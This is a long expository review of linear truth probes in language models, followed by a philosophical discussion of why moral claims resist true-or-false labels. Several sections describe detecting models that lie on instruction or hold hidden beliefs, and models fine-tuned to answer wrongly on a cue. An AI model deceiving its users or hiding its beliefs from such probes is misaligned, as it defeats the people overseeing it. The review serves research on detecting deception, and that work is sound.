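The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The outputs cluster near 0 and 1 if λ is too small, and all move towards the overall share of positive labels if it is too large. The reported probabilities therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

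A strong penalty also changes the probe's direction. When the weights are close to zero, the probe gives every statement nearly the same output, and the change in w that reduces cross-entropy fastest is proportional to μ⁺ − μ⁻. A very heavily regularised logistic regression therefore points in the same direction as difference in means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the two methods on medical questions to isolate the penalty's effect. This comparison is harder to interpret because difference in means, despite having no explicit penalty, gives the same direction as a probe with an extremely strong one.

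### Contrast-consistent search

All the methods so far need labels, which may be wrong or unavailable. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies instead on the logic of negation. It works as follows:

1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
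2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to give each pair two outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, that minimise the loss below.
4. Average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get the final output for the question.

The loss for each pair is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The confidence term is zero when at least one of them is 0. Burns and colleagues included the confidence term because a probe could otherwise make the consistency term zero by outputting 0.5 for everything.

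The same loss applies to a statement and its negation. The table gives its value for several pairs of outputs.

| p⁺ (statement) | p⁻ (negation) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

CCS penalises suspended judgement. Outputs of 0.5 for both a claim and its negation are consistent but give a loss of 0.25, the highest for any consistent pair. Even 0.7 and 0.3 give a higher loss than a confident answer, so 0.7 is not the ideal output for any group of statements. Rejecting both the claim and its negation, with outputs of 0, gives a loss of 1, four times the loss for suspending judgement.

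Burns and colleagues justify the confidence term by the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. They designed CCS for questions with well-defined answers and leave questions without clear-cut answers to future work. Applying CCS to "Eating meat is wrong" assumes that either this claim or its negation is true. The training objective would penalize a probe for scoring both as untrue, even if the model represented them that way.

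The loss also has an accidental bias. The best constant output for a probe is 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the confidence term is low only when an output is near 0. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrected this by also counting outputs near 1 as confident. In that version, accepting both a claim and its negation gives a loss of 1, the same as rejecting both, but assigning 0.5 to each still gives a loss of 0.25.

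In the original tests, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%. All five models predate 2023. CCS doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

### What CCS finds

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent under negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. If a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, the probe only has to output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The feature could be the first letter of the question, or whether a vegetarian would answer "yes". The proof doesn't show that training finds such probes or that a linear probe can express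 them.

Their experiments suggest that CCS training often finds features other than the correct answer. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly instead. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

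Schouten and Bloem studied why CCS works when it does. Using Llama 2 7B and three of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, they trained probes with each term of the loss separately. The confidence term alone reached average accuracies of 96% to 100%, while the consistency term alone reached only 64% to 70%. Activations barely vary along many directions, and a probe that uses one of these outputs about 0.5 for every input, which is consistent but uninformative. The confidence term favours directions with a lot of variation, and in carefully built pairs, truth is often one of these. Removing this term, which penalises suspended judgement, would therefore break the method in most cases.

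CCS tends to find a feature other than truth when that feature varies more than truth does. COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, asks questions such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. Schouten and Bloem found that the most consistent direction in this dataset tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second most consistent direction picked the right answer 70% of the time. This problem seems especially likely with moral statements, since wrongdoing is usually unpleasant to read about.

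CCS can also give different results each time it is trained. On SNLI, a dataset of image descriptions, 30 probes that differed only in their random starting weights ranged in accuracy from 49% to 90%. Schouten and Bloem replaced the training process with a direct calculation, which always gives the same answer and scored 82%. Schouten and colleagues instead required the activations of each pair to be mirror images, which made training more stable without changing performance much.

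Researchers still use CCS, including on value-laden statements. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied it to pairs such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They caution that CCS outputs are not probabilities in the classical sense and may not sum to 1 for contradictory statements.

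### Comparing the methods

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, compared seven probing methods on models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, when the prompt mentions Bob, the model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

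They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. To succeed, a probe had to keep tracking the correct answer on harder questions that the model was now answering wrongly. They measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

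The floor is an AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's answers. The ceiling is 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt. Some methods use the activation at the end of the question, and others use a contrast pair, as CCS does.

| Method | Reads | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Question | 68% |
| Difference in means | Question | 69% |
| LDA | Question | 60% |
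| Logistic regression | Contrast pair | 75% |
| Difference in means | Contrast pair | 72% |
| CCS | Contrast pair | 54% |
| CCS trained on all questions | Contrast pair | 15% |

Logistic regression and difference in means performed almost equally. LDA did worse, as one would expect if its correction fits the training questions but not the test questions. CCS did worse than the other methods that use contrast pairs. CCS needs no labels, so it could also be trained on the questions that matter most, including the hard ones with Bob in the prompt, but this cut its result to 15%. It was also sensitive to wording. With a mixture of prompt templates for Mistral 7B, the gap recovered by CCS fell from 67% to −1%, while difference in means on single questions stayed at 74%.

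AUROC measures only ordering, so these results show which methods find a direction that transfers, but not which output a number close to q.

Newer comparisons have been less encouraging. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models and concluded that common probing methods don't find a reliable truth direction that transfers. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS reached about 99% on simple statements about cities and Spanish words, but did little better than guessing on COPA and one other reasoning dataset. Their direct calculation did about as badly on those two datasets, so the dataset mattered more than the choice between these methods.

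The choice of layer can matter as much as the objective. Mallen and colleagues found that logistic regression probes in middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer when Bob replaced Alice, but probes in later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's wrong answer. Training on prompts with Alice can't prevent this, and neither can picking the layer that scores highest on held-out prompts with Alice, because the correct answer and the model's answer are the same in all of them.

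They therefore used the earliest layer that performs nearly as well as the best one. Its AUROC must exceed 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin over 0.5. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.9, the rule selects the first layer to reach 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88. Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern in UnifiedQA, a model in which one half reads the question and the other produces the answer. When they put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5% in the answering half but held steady in the reading half.

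## Does the probe track truth or something that usually goes with it?

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth and changes little else, so a truth probe's output should reverse too, but early probes often failed this test. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann rebuilt the probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues, and tested them on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on plain statements such as "The moon orbits around the Earth", failed on the negated versions. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that matches truth in the training data but not elsewhere. According to Schouten and colleagues, the probes failed even when the training data included negated statements.

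Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that good results on simple facts can't establish that a probe detects truth, because other properties, such as being widely believed, match truth on the same statements. Requiring consistency, as CCS does, doesn't solve this. People who accept a claim usually reject its negation, so a probe that tracked popular opinion could also be consistent. Popular opinion differs from truth on misconceptions, but a carefully built set of uncontroversial statements leaves those out.

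To find out which property a probe tracks, researchers have to test it where truth and the alternatives disagree. Negation is the best-understood case.

### Why negation breaks a probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with a simple model of the activation at the end of a statement:

activation = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and form. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way, from true to false, when the statement contains a "not".

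τ·p is 1 when the claim, with any "not" removed, is true. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τ·p = (−1) × (−1) = 1, the same as for "Paris is in France". In statements about cities, t_P therefore captures whether the city and the country belong together. Marks and Tegmark suspected that their probes were mixing up this kind of feature with truth.

Suppose a difference-in-means probe trains only on affirmative statements. The true ones average μ + t_G + t_P and the false ones average μ − t_G − t_P, so the probe's direction is proportional to t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the true average minus the false average is 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between their average scores is

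(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the two directions. The probe works on negations if t_G is longer, fails to separate them if the lengths are equal, and gets them backwards if t_P is longer. The table gives examples in which the two directions are at right angles.

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Score gap, affirmative | Score gap, negated |
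|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | −6 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 6 |

The probes in the top and bottom rows have the same gap on affirmative statements, so no test using only affirmative statements could distinguish them. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem, because t_P cancels out of the averages and leaves only t_G.

Bürger and colleagues fitted this model to Llama 3 8B using statements on six topics, holding out one topic at a time for testing. On the held-out topic, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements with high accuracy, while t_P did well on affirmative statements but got almost every negated one wrong. The same two directions appeared in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B. For these tests, the researchers subtracted each dataset's own average activation from its data, including the held-out data. The results therefore show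 that t_G transfers across topics, but not that a threshold learned on one topic works on another.

*Truth is Universal* also reports a classifier built from these directions, which reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. The paper's conference slides report 93.8% for a linear classifier on lies that a model told in 52 realistic scenarios.

The balance between the two directions depends on the layer, and the probes' performance on negations changes with it, as the formula predicts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations and t_G about 10%. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had used in Llama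 3 8B. In the middle layers, t_G explained more than t_P, and the probes began to work on negations.

The two-direction model also explains why Marks and Tegmark's directions for plain and negated city statements gradually aligned across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. It represents these directions as t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P. Their dot product is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so they are opposed when t_P is longer, perpendicular when t_G and t_P have equal length, and aligned when t_G is longer. The equal importance of t_G and t_P is therefore a stage in LLaMA's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

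In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a non-linear probe trained and tested on negated statements did as well as one trained and tested on the originals. This suggests that the information was in the activations and that the earlier probes had learned the wrong way to extract it. The result is harder to reconcile with the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found after training on negations, though the newer study also used newer models.

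### How much can wording explain?

Negation is not the only possible shortcut. Garg's classifier, which uses only letters and words, gives a floor that a probe has to beat before its score is evidence about the model. Garg measures how much of the remaining room the probe covers:

share of headroom = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 1, the published transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations gives (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. When training and testing both use number comparisons, the baseline is already almost at the ceiling.

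Garg also tested whether a word-based classifier trained on plain and negated city statements transfers to negated translation statements. Its accuracy was 0.50, while the published probes scored 0.96 to 0.99, so word patterns can't explain the probes' success on this transfer.

The same check weakens the evidence from some other well-known probes. Probes that predict a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a word-based classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy is weak evidence of what the model represents.

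Moral statements may have a high floor too, because words like "lied" and "stole" appear mostly in descriptions of wrongdoing. A low floor rules out shortcuts in the text itself, but the probe could still be tracking a property that the model computes from the text, such as how likely a statement is.

### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes track properties other than truth by building datasets in which the false answer has such a property in its favour. They applied a range of published probes to Llama 3.3 70B, including a logistic regression trained on plain and negated statements about cities and Spanish words, following work by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues.

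| Test | Property of the false answer | AUROC of this truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | More likely than the true answer | 0.98 |
| Persona belief | Matches what the model's character believes | 0.62 |
| Compliance | Follows a formatting instruction | 0.07 |

In the likelihood test, the prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which leads the model to predict another one. The probe still ranked true answers above false ones almost every time. This is stronger evidence against the likelihood explanation than the earlier results on negated statements, because it concerns answers in context.

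In the persona test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13. According to the prompt, the character may or may not state this belief. The probe did only slightly better than guessing.

In the compliance test, a question such as "What is 7+6?" comes with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the false one, "[11]", follows it. The probe's AUROC of 0.07 means that it scored the false answer higher in 93% of comparisons. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to be honest, so that falsehood and disobedience become associated in the activations. The probe may instead detect whether a reply is correct in a broad sense, in which "(13)" is wrong because it ignores the requested format, even though the number is right.

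The truth probe was trained on bare sentences, so the chat format could have contributed to these failures. A version trained on the same facts in chat format improved to 0.79 on persona belief but only to 0.11 on compliance. All but one of the other published probes also scored below 0.5 on compliance. The exception scored 0.96 on compliance but 0.00 on persona belief.

The researchers then added training examples in which the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. They paired each prompt with both a true and a false answer and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. The answer that followed the instruction was also the more likely one, and it was always false. A new linear probe trained on this mixture scored 1.00 on all three tests. This is unsurprising, because the added examples were designed to separate truth from likelihood and compliance.

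A separate dataset of characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, provides better evidence. Von Klinski and colleagues placed a true and a false answer after the same character prompt, so the prompt couldn't reveal which answer was true. The new probe scored 0.98 and the ordinary truth probe scored 0.61. Cooney's probe, which uses the question "Did you lie?", scored 0.33. It had scored 0.90 when true answers followed a normal assistant prompt and false ones followed a character prompt, but a probe could succeed in that easier setup by detecting the prompt. Political personas raise the same problem for contested claims.

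The activations of Llama 3.3 70B therefore contain a direction that separates facts from a character's claims, but training a probe on simple sentences didn't find it. Removing known shortcuts may not always be enough. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the likelihood, persona and compliance tests but scored 0.17 on the characters who reject facts, so it must have been tracking some other property.

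### Harder statements and different instructions

Most of these statements need only one remembered fact or one simple calculation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used statements that need more steps, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain city statements transferred well to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and". It did much worse on statements that required counting within a list of five cities.

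Training on harder statements didn't solve this. A probe trained on counts over two cities scored 0.57 on five-city lists, whereas a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. So the activations carried information about whether the longer counts were right, but not along the direction learned from the shorter ones. This may be because a model can check a two-city list by verifying each city, without counting. Arithmetic showed the same weakness, with probes trained on equations with two operations scoring below 0.65 on equations with three.

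The study didn't check the models' own answers. Some of the failures may occur because an 8-billion-parameter model can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) while reading it, and so has no internal judgement for a probe to detect.

Instructions also changed the probes' direction. The researchers trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two versions gave nearly perpendicular directions in many layers. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, which suggests that the main difference is between reading a statement and judging it.

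Asking the question also improved transfer in some cases. Probes trained on arithmetic with a single operation averaged 0.96 on simple factual statements without the question and 1.00 with it. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred weakly without the question but averaged 0.96 with it. A probe is therefore most reliable on prompts like those used in its training. These results come from four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

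### Unfamiliar wording

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested whether probes can still separate true statements from false ones when the wording becomes unusual but the meaning stays the same. The researchers added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a poor score can't come from a probe failing to transfer between wordings.

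They measured a statement's unfamiliarity by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln(probability) over the statement's tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives every token 1/100, the perplexity is 100. They checked this measure against the public training data of the OLMo models and confirmed that statements with high perplexity contain word sequences that are rarer there.

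On the original true/false statements, linear and non-linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The AUROCs fell as the statements' perplexity rose, and they fell at a similar rate even on questions the model answered correctly in an ordinary benchmark. A correct answer therefore does not guarantee a stable internal representation.

Among the models compared, the performance of non-linear probes declined most steeply on Llama 3.1 70B and barely at all on Gemma 3 4B. But when asked directly, larger Llama models were somewhat more robust than smaller ones.

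Unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation, though, because translation reduced probe scores sharply without raising perplexity. Some alterations may also remove information, since a typo in a city's name can make it unclear which city the statement is about. The experiment shows that the separation between true and false statements is fragile, but it doesn't show that probes on ordinary text detect something other than truth.

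### What comes before the statement

Statements usually follow other text, which can change whether they are true. Schouten and colleagues gave models a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" followed by a claim such as "The children are wet". They also used school science questions, with background facts as premises and a proposed answer as the claim.

The table gives average outputs for logistic regression probes on the science questions in Llama 2 7B, using each probe's most accurate layer.

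| Probe trained on | Premises support the answer | No premises | Premises contradict the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without premises | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Questions with premises | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Both probes responded to the premises in the right direction, and the one trained with premises responded more strongly. To check whether the content of the premises mattered, Schouten and colleagues replaced them with unrelated statements or random characters. They compared the resulting change with the change from the real premises:

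relative effect = |output with irrelevant text − output alone| / |output with real premises − output alone|

The relative effect is the size of the change that irrelevant premises cause in a probe's output, divided by the size of the change that real premises cause. If real premises move the output from 0.5 to 0.8 and irrelevant ones move it to 0.77, the relative effect is 0.9. It should be zero for a probe that responds only to relevant evidence. For the probe trained without premises, it was 0.90 with unrelated statements and 1.04 with random characters, so gibberish moved the output about as far as real evidence did. For the probe trained with premises, it was 0.58 and 0.52. The measure ignores the direction of the change, so a probe can be highly accurate and still do badly on it.

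Schouten and colleagues also compared premises presented as correct with the same premises presented as incorrect. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive to this difference than the base version. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even those it would otherwise represent as false. A probe may then be detecting what the preceding text presents as true. Placing an article that condemns meat-eating before a moral claim could likewise change the probe's output for that claim.

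*How Context Shapes Truth* examined how context affects the activation directions, rather than the outputs, of four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, the researchers told the model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another. They subtracted the activation for the false response from that for the true response to get a direction, then measured the angle between the directions found with and without a relevant passage. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never matched. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the direction 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did.

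However, this angle isn't specific to truth. Swapping the true and false labels for a statement would reverse both directions and leave the angle between them unchanged. The angle measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, whichever response is true.

### Instructions to lie

When a model lies on request, its answers differ from the truth, which should make it possible to tell whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's answers. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 97% of plain statements correctly under the neutral prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. For negated statements, the figures were 94% and 32%.

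The researchers trained separate probes for each of the three prompts to predict the model's answer, and the probes were accurate for all three. They take this to suggest that the model preserves the facts and that later layers switch the answer. But when a model almost always says the opposite of the truth, its answer can nearly always be inferred from the truth, so a probe trained to predict the answer could use either one.

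A better test is to train a probe on honest answers and apply it unchanged to dishonest ones. Mallen and colleagues did something similar with models finetuned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. Probes trained on Alice's prompts usually kept tracking the correct answer on Bob's when they read from the middle layers.

Long and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few active features out of thousands. On statements about cities, the average features under the truthful prompt were similar to those under the neutral prompt but differed sharply from those under the deceptive one, especially around layers 10 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. These averages combine true and false statements, and the deceptive prompt contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly", so the shift could reflect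 the instruction itself, without any reversal of the truth direction.

### When does a probe measure belief?

Even a probe that avoids all these shortcuts might not detect something the model treats as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree, and none is enough by itself.

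**Accuracy** means that the representation matches the facts on questions where the model probably knows the answer. Current probes meet this standard for simple facts, but much less reliably for counting and arithmetic. Probes also need to match the model's beliefs when its statements don't. Cooney tested detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, only a detector that read the model's written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It did well partly because Cooney had also used written reasoning to verify the beliefs.

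**Coherence** means that the representation respects logic and probability. Current probes are at best partly coherent. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements usually rank negations correctly in middle layers, but coherence also requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1. A probe that gives every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.3 has a perfect AUROC, but its outputs for a claim and its negation add up to 1.2. A coherent judgement about a claim also shouldn't change when unrelated random characters are added to the text.

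**Uniformity** means that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects. Probes transfer well between some topics, such as from statements about cities to statements about Spanish vocabulary. They often fail when the task becomes harder or the prompt changes, so uniformity does not hold across the range of situations in which people would want to use a probe. Transfer to other kinds of truth, such as ethical truth, and to lies told to please a user needs separate tests.

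**Use** means that the representation affects what the model does. Marks and Tegmark found direct evidence of this when their interventions changed how a model labelled Spanish translations. Schouten and colleagues found a related effect inside Llama 2 13B. When they moved the activations of supporting premises towards "false", the probe's output for the claims that followed from them fell by up to about ten percentage points. Directions from logistic regression had a smaller effect than those from difference in means. These experiments show that models use the directions in particular tasks, but not that they rely on them whenever they generate text.

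The accuracy standard is hard to apply to moral claims. To check whether a probe classifies "Eating meat is wrong" correctly, researchers would first have to settle the moral question, or decide that it has no true answer. They can test for coherence, uniformity and use without doing this, but a probe that tracked a consistent moral outlook could meet all three standards without detecting moral truth.

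## Why do some claims resist a true-or-false label?

Anyone can check a map to label "The city of Paris is in France" as true. Other sentences can't be labeled this way, for at least four reasons: nobody, or just not the model, may know the answer; the facts may leave the sentence neither true nor false; people may disagree about it; or the sentence may not state a fact. Each reason requires a different target, so anyone building a dataset has to know which one applies.

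### Nobody knows, or the model doesn't

"Shakespeare sneezed on his tenth birthday" is either true or false, but no surviving record could settle which. A sensible target is a probability that reflects the labeller's evidence. If a diary turned up, it would move the target towards 0 or 1 without changing whether he sneezed.

Sometimes a statement has a correct label but the model lacks the answer, as in the earlier example of Bissau. A probe may then have no judgement to detect.

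### The facts leave a gap

If three of five patients who took a drug improved, "the patients improved" isn't true, because two didn't, and "the patients didn't improve" isn't true either, because three did. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) uses this example of what linguists call a truth-value gap. A plural sentence such as "the patients improved" is true if every member of the group has the property, false if no member does, and neither if only some do. Adding "not" swaps true and false but leaves the gap. "All the patients improved" has no gap, and in this example it is false.

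One explanation is that "the patients" has two readings, "all the patients" and "some of the patients", and the sentence is true only if both readings are true and false only if both are false. Three of the five patients improved, so the "some" reading is true, the "all" reading is false, and the sentence is neither true nor false. Philosophers call this method supervaluation. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) defines a gap more generally as a case where neither a sentence nor its negation counts as true.

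A claim can fall into a truth-value gap even when all the relevant facts are known. Nakshbandi and colleagues chose the label "Neither" over "Unknown" because their texts state exactly how many members of the group have the property, so further investigation would not settle whether the claim is true or false.

They tested seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 such scenarios. The models were nearly perfect when everyone or no one in the group had the property. In mixed groups, they answered "Neither" to both the plain sentence and its negation in only 5% of scenarios on average, and the best model reached 15%. They called the negated sentence false 84% of the time. When the models wrote out their reasoning before calling the plain sentence false, 92% of the explanations restated "the" as "all". Explaining the rule in the prompt raised one model's "Neither" rate from 1% to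 56%, but it made Llama 3.1 8B call both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%. The tests measured the models' answers rather than their activations, so the models might still represent a gap differently from an ordinary falsehood.

The label "neither" also has vague boundaries. People often accept "the patients improved" when nearly all of them did, so speakers can disagree about when the sentence stops being true and becomes neither true nor false.

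Contrast-consistent search penalises the right treatment of these pairs, because its loss is high when a probe rejects both a statement and its negation.

### People disagree

The claim "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" divides Americans, but it is about what happened. Courts, recounts and audits found no fraud large enough to have changed the result, so the label is "false" no matter how many people believe the claim. Disagreement among well-informed people can be a reason to doubt the label on a factual claim, but the claim is still either true or false.

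Whether a claim is normative is separate from whether people contest it. "Torturing for fun is wrong" is normative, but almost nobody disputes it.

| | Widely agreed | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "The city of Paris is in France" | "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" |
| Normative | "Torturing for fun is wrong" | "Eating meat is wrong" |

The voter-fraud example comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, whose datasets cover all four cells. Besides uncontroversial facts and everyday actions, they assembled 360 disputed statements on topics such as climate change and election integrity, and 300 disputed actions on topics such as abortion and gun ownership. Each disputed item is paired with its opposite, and an AI model predicted which item in each pair liberals would endorse and which conservatives would. Predicted endorsement doesn't show whether a claim is true, and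 neither does a soft label such as the share of annotators who accept it.

Experiments need to separate these two properties. If a probe gives odd scores to claims about abortion, the cause could be that the claims are moral or that people argue about them. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by including moral claims that people agree on and factual claims that they dispute.

The line between descriptive and normative claims is not always clear. "The soldier was brave" both describes and praises the soldier's behavior. Philosophers call words like "brave" and "honest" thick terms because they combine description with evaluation.

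### The sentence may not state a fact

A command such as "Close the door" is neither true nor false, so it doesn't belong in a dataset of true and false statements. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that "Stealing money is wrong" is also neither true nor false, even though it has the grammar of a statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, he compared it to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval.

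On Ayer's view, no discovery could make "Stealing money is wrong" true. "The patients improved" lacks a truth value for a different reason, since it would have been true if all five patients had recovered. A dataset that labels both sentences "neither" therefore doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

"Eating meat is wrong" could resist a label for any of the four reasons. There may be a moral fact that nobody has established. The sentence may have a gap, if eating meat is wrong in some circumstances and not in others. People disagree about it. It also may not be the kind of sentence that states a fact. Which of these reasons apply depends partly on what moral language does, and philosophers have several answers to that.

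### What the main positions imply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. A realist would label "Eating meat is wrong" true or false and treat doubt about it as uncertainty about a fact, like doubt about whether Shakespeare sneezed on a particular day. If 70% of annotators accept the claim and 30% reject it, one group is mistaken. Even unanimous annotators could be wrong, since many realists hold that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks.

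Error theorists agree that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but hold that they always fail because nothing is right or wrong. They regard moral talk much as an atheist regards talk of God. John Mackie, who coined the term "error theory" in 1977, argued that moral claims presuppose demands that bind people regardless of what they want, and that no such demands exist. Opponents can reply that morality doesn't presuppose such demands, or that the demands do exist.

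On this view, "Stealing is wrong" is false and "Stealing is not wrong" is true, just as "My dog is not a unicorn" is true. In everyday conversation, "not wrong" implies "permissible", but error theorists reject that implication because "Stealing is morally permissible" also assigns stealing a moral status. Their labels would make a poor training set. Every sentence of the form "X is wrong" would be labeled false and every "X is not wrong" true, so a probe could succeed by detecting the word "not". Some error theorists prefer "untrue" to "false" and would label the claims "neither", because they think the concept of wrongness is too confused for the claims to have any truth value.

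Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of describing anything. Ayer and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed early versions of this view at about the same time. In Carnap's version, "Killing is evil" means the same as "Do not kill". On both versions, moral sentences have no truth value, so a dataset should either leave them out or label them "neither".

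Several observations favour expressivism. People who judge an act wrong are usually motivated to avoid it, which makes sense if the judgement is an attitude. Moral disputes often persist after the parties agree on every other fact. People seldom defer to experts about right and wrong the way they do about plate tectonics. None of these observations is decisive. For example, a realist can reply to the first that some people sincerely accept moral claims without being motivated by them at all.

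Expressing disapproval is also different from reporting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* compares the expressivist's idea to booing, which expresses dislike without reporting it. "I disapprove of stealing" is a descriptive claim about the speaker, and it is true if the speaker disapproves. "Most people think that stealing is wrong" is also descriptive, and a survey can check it.

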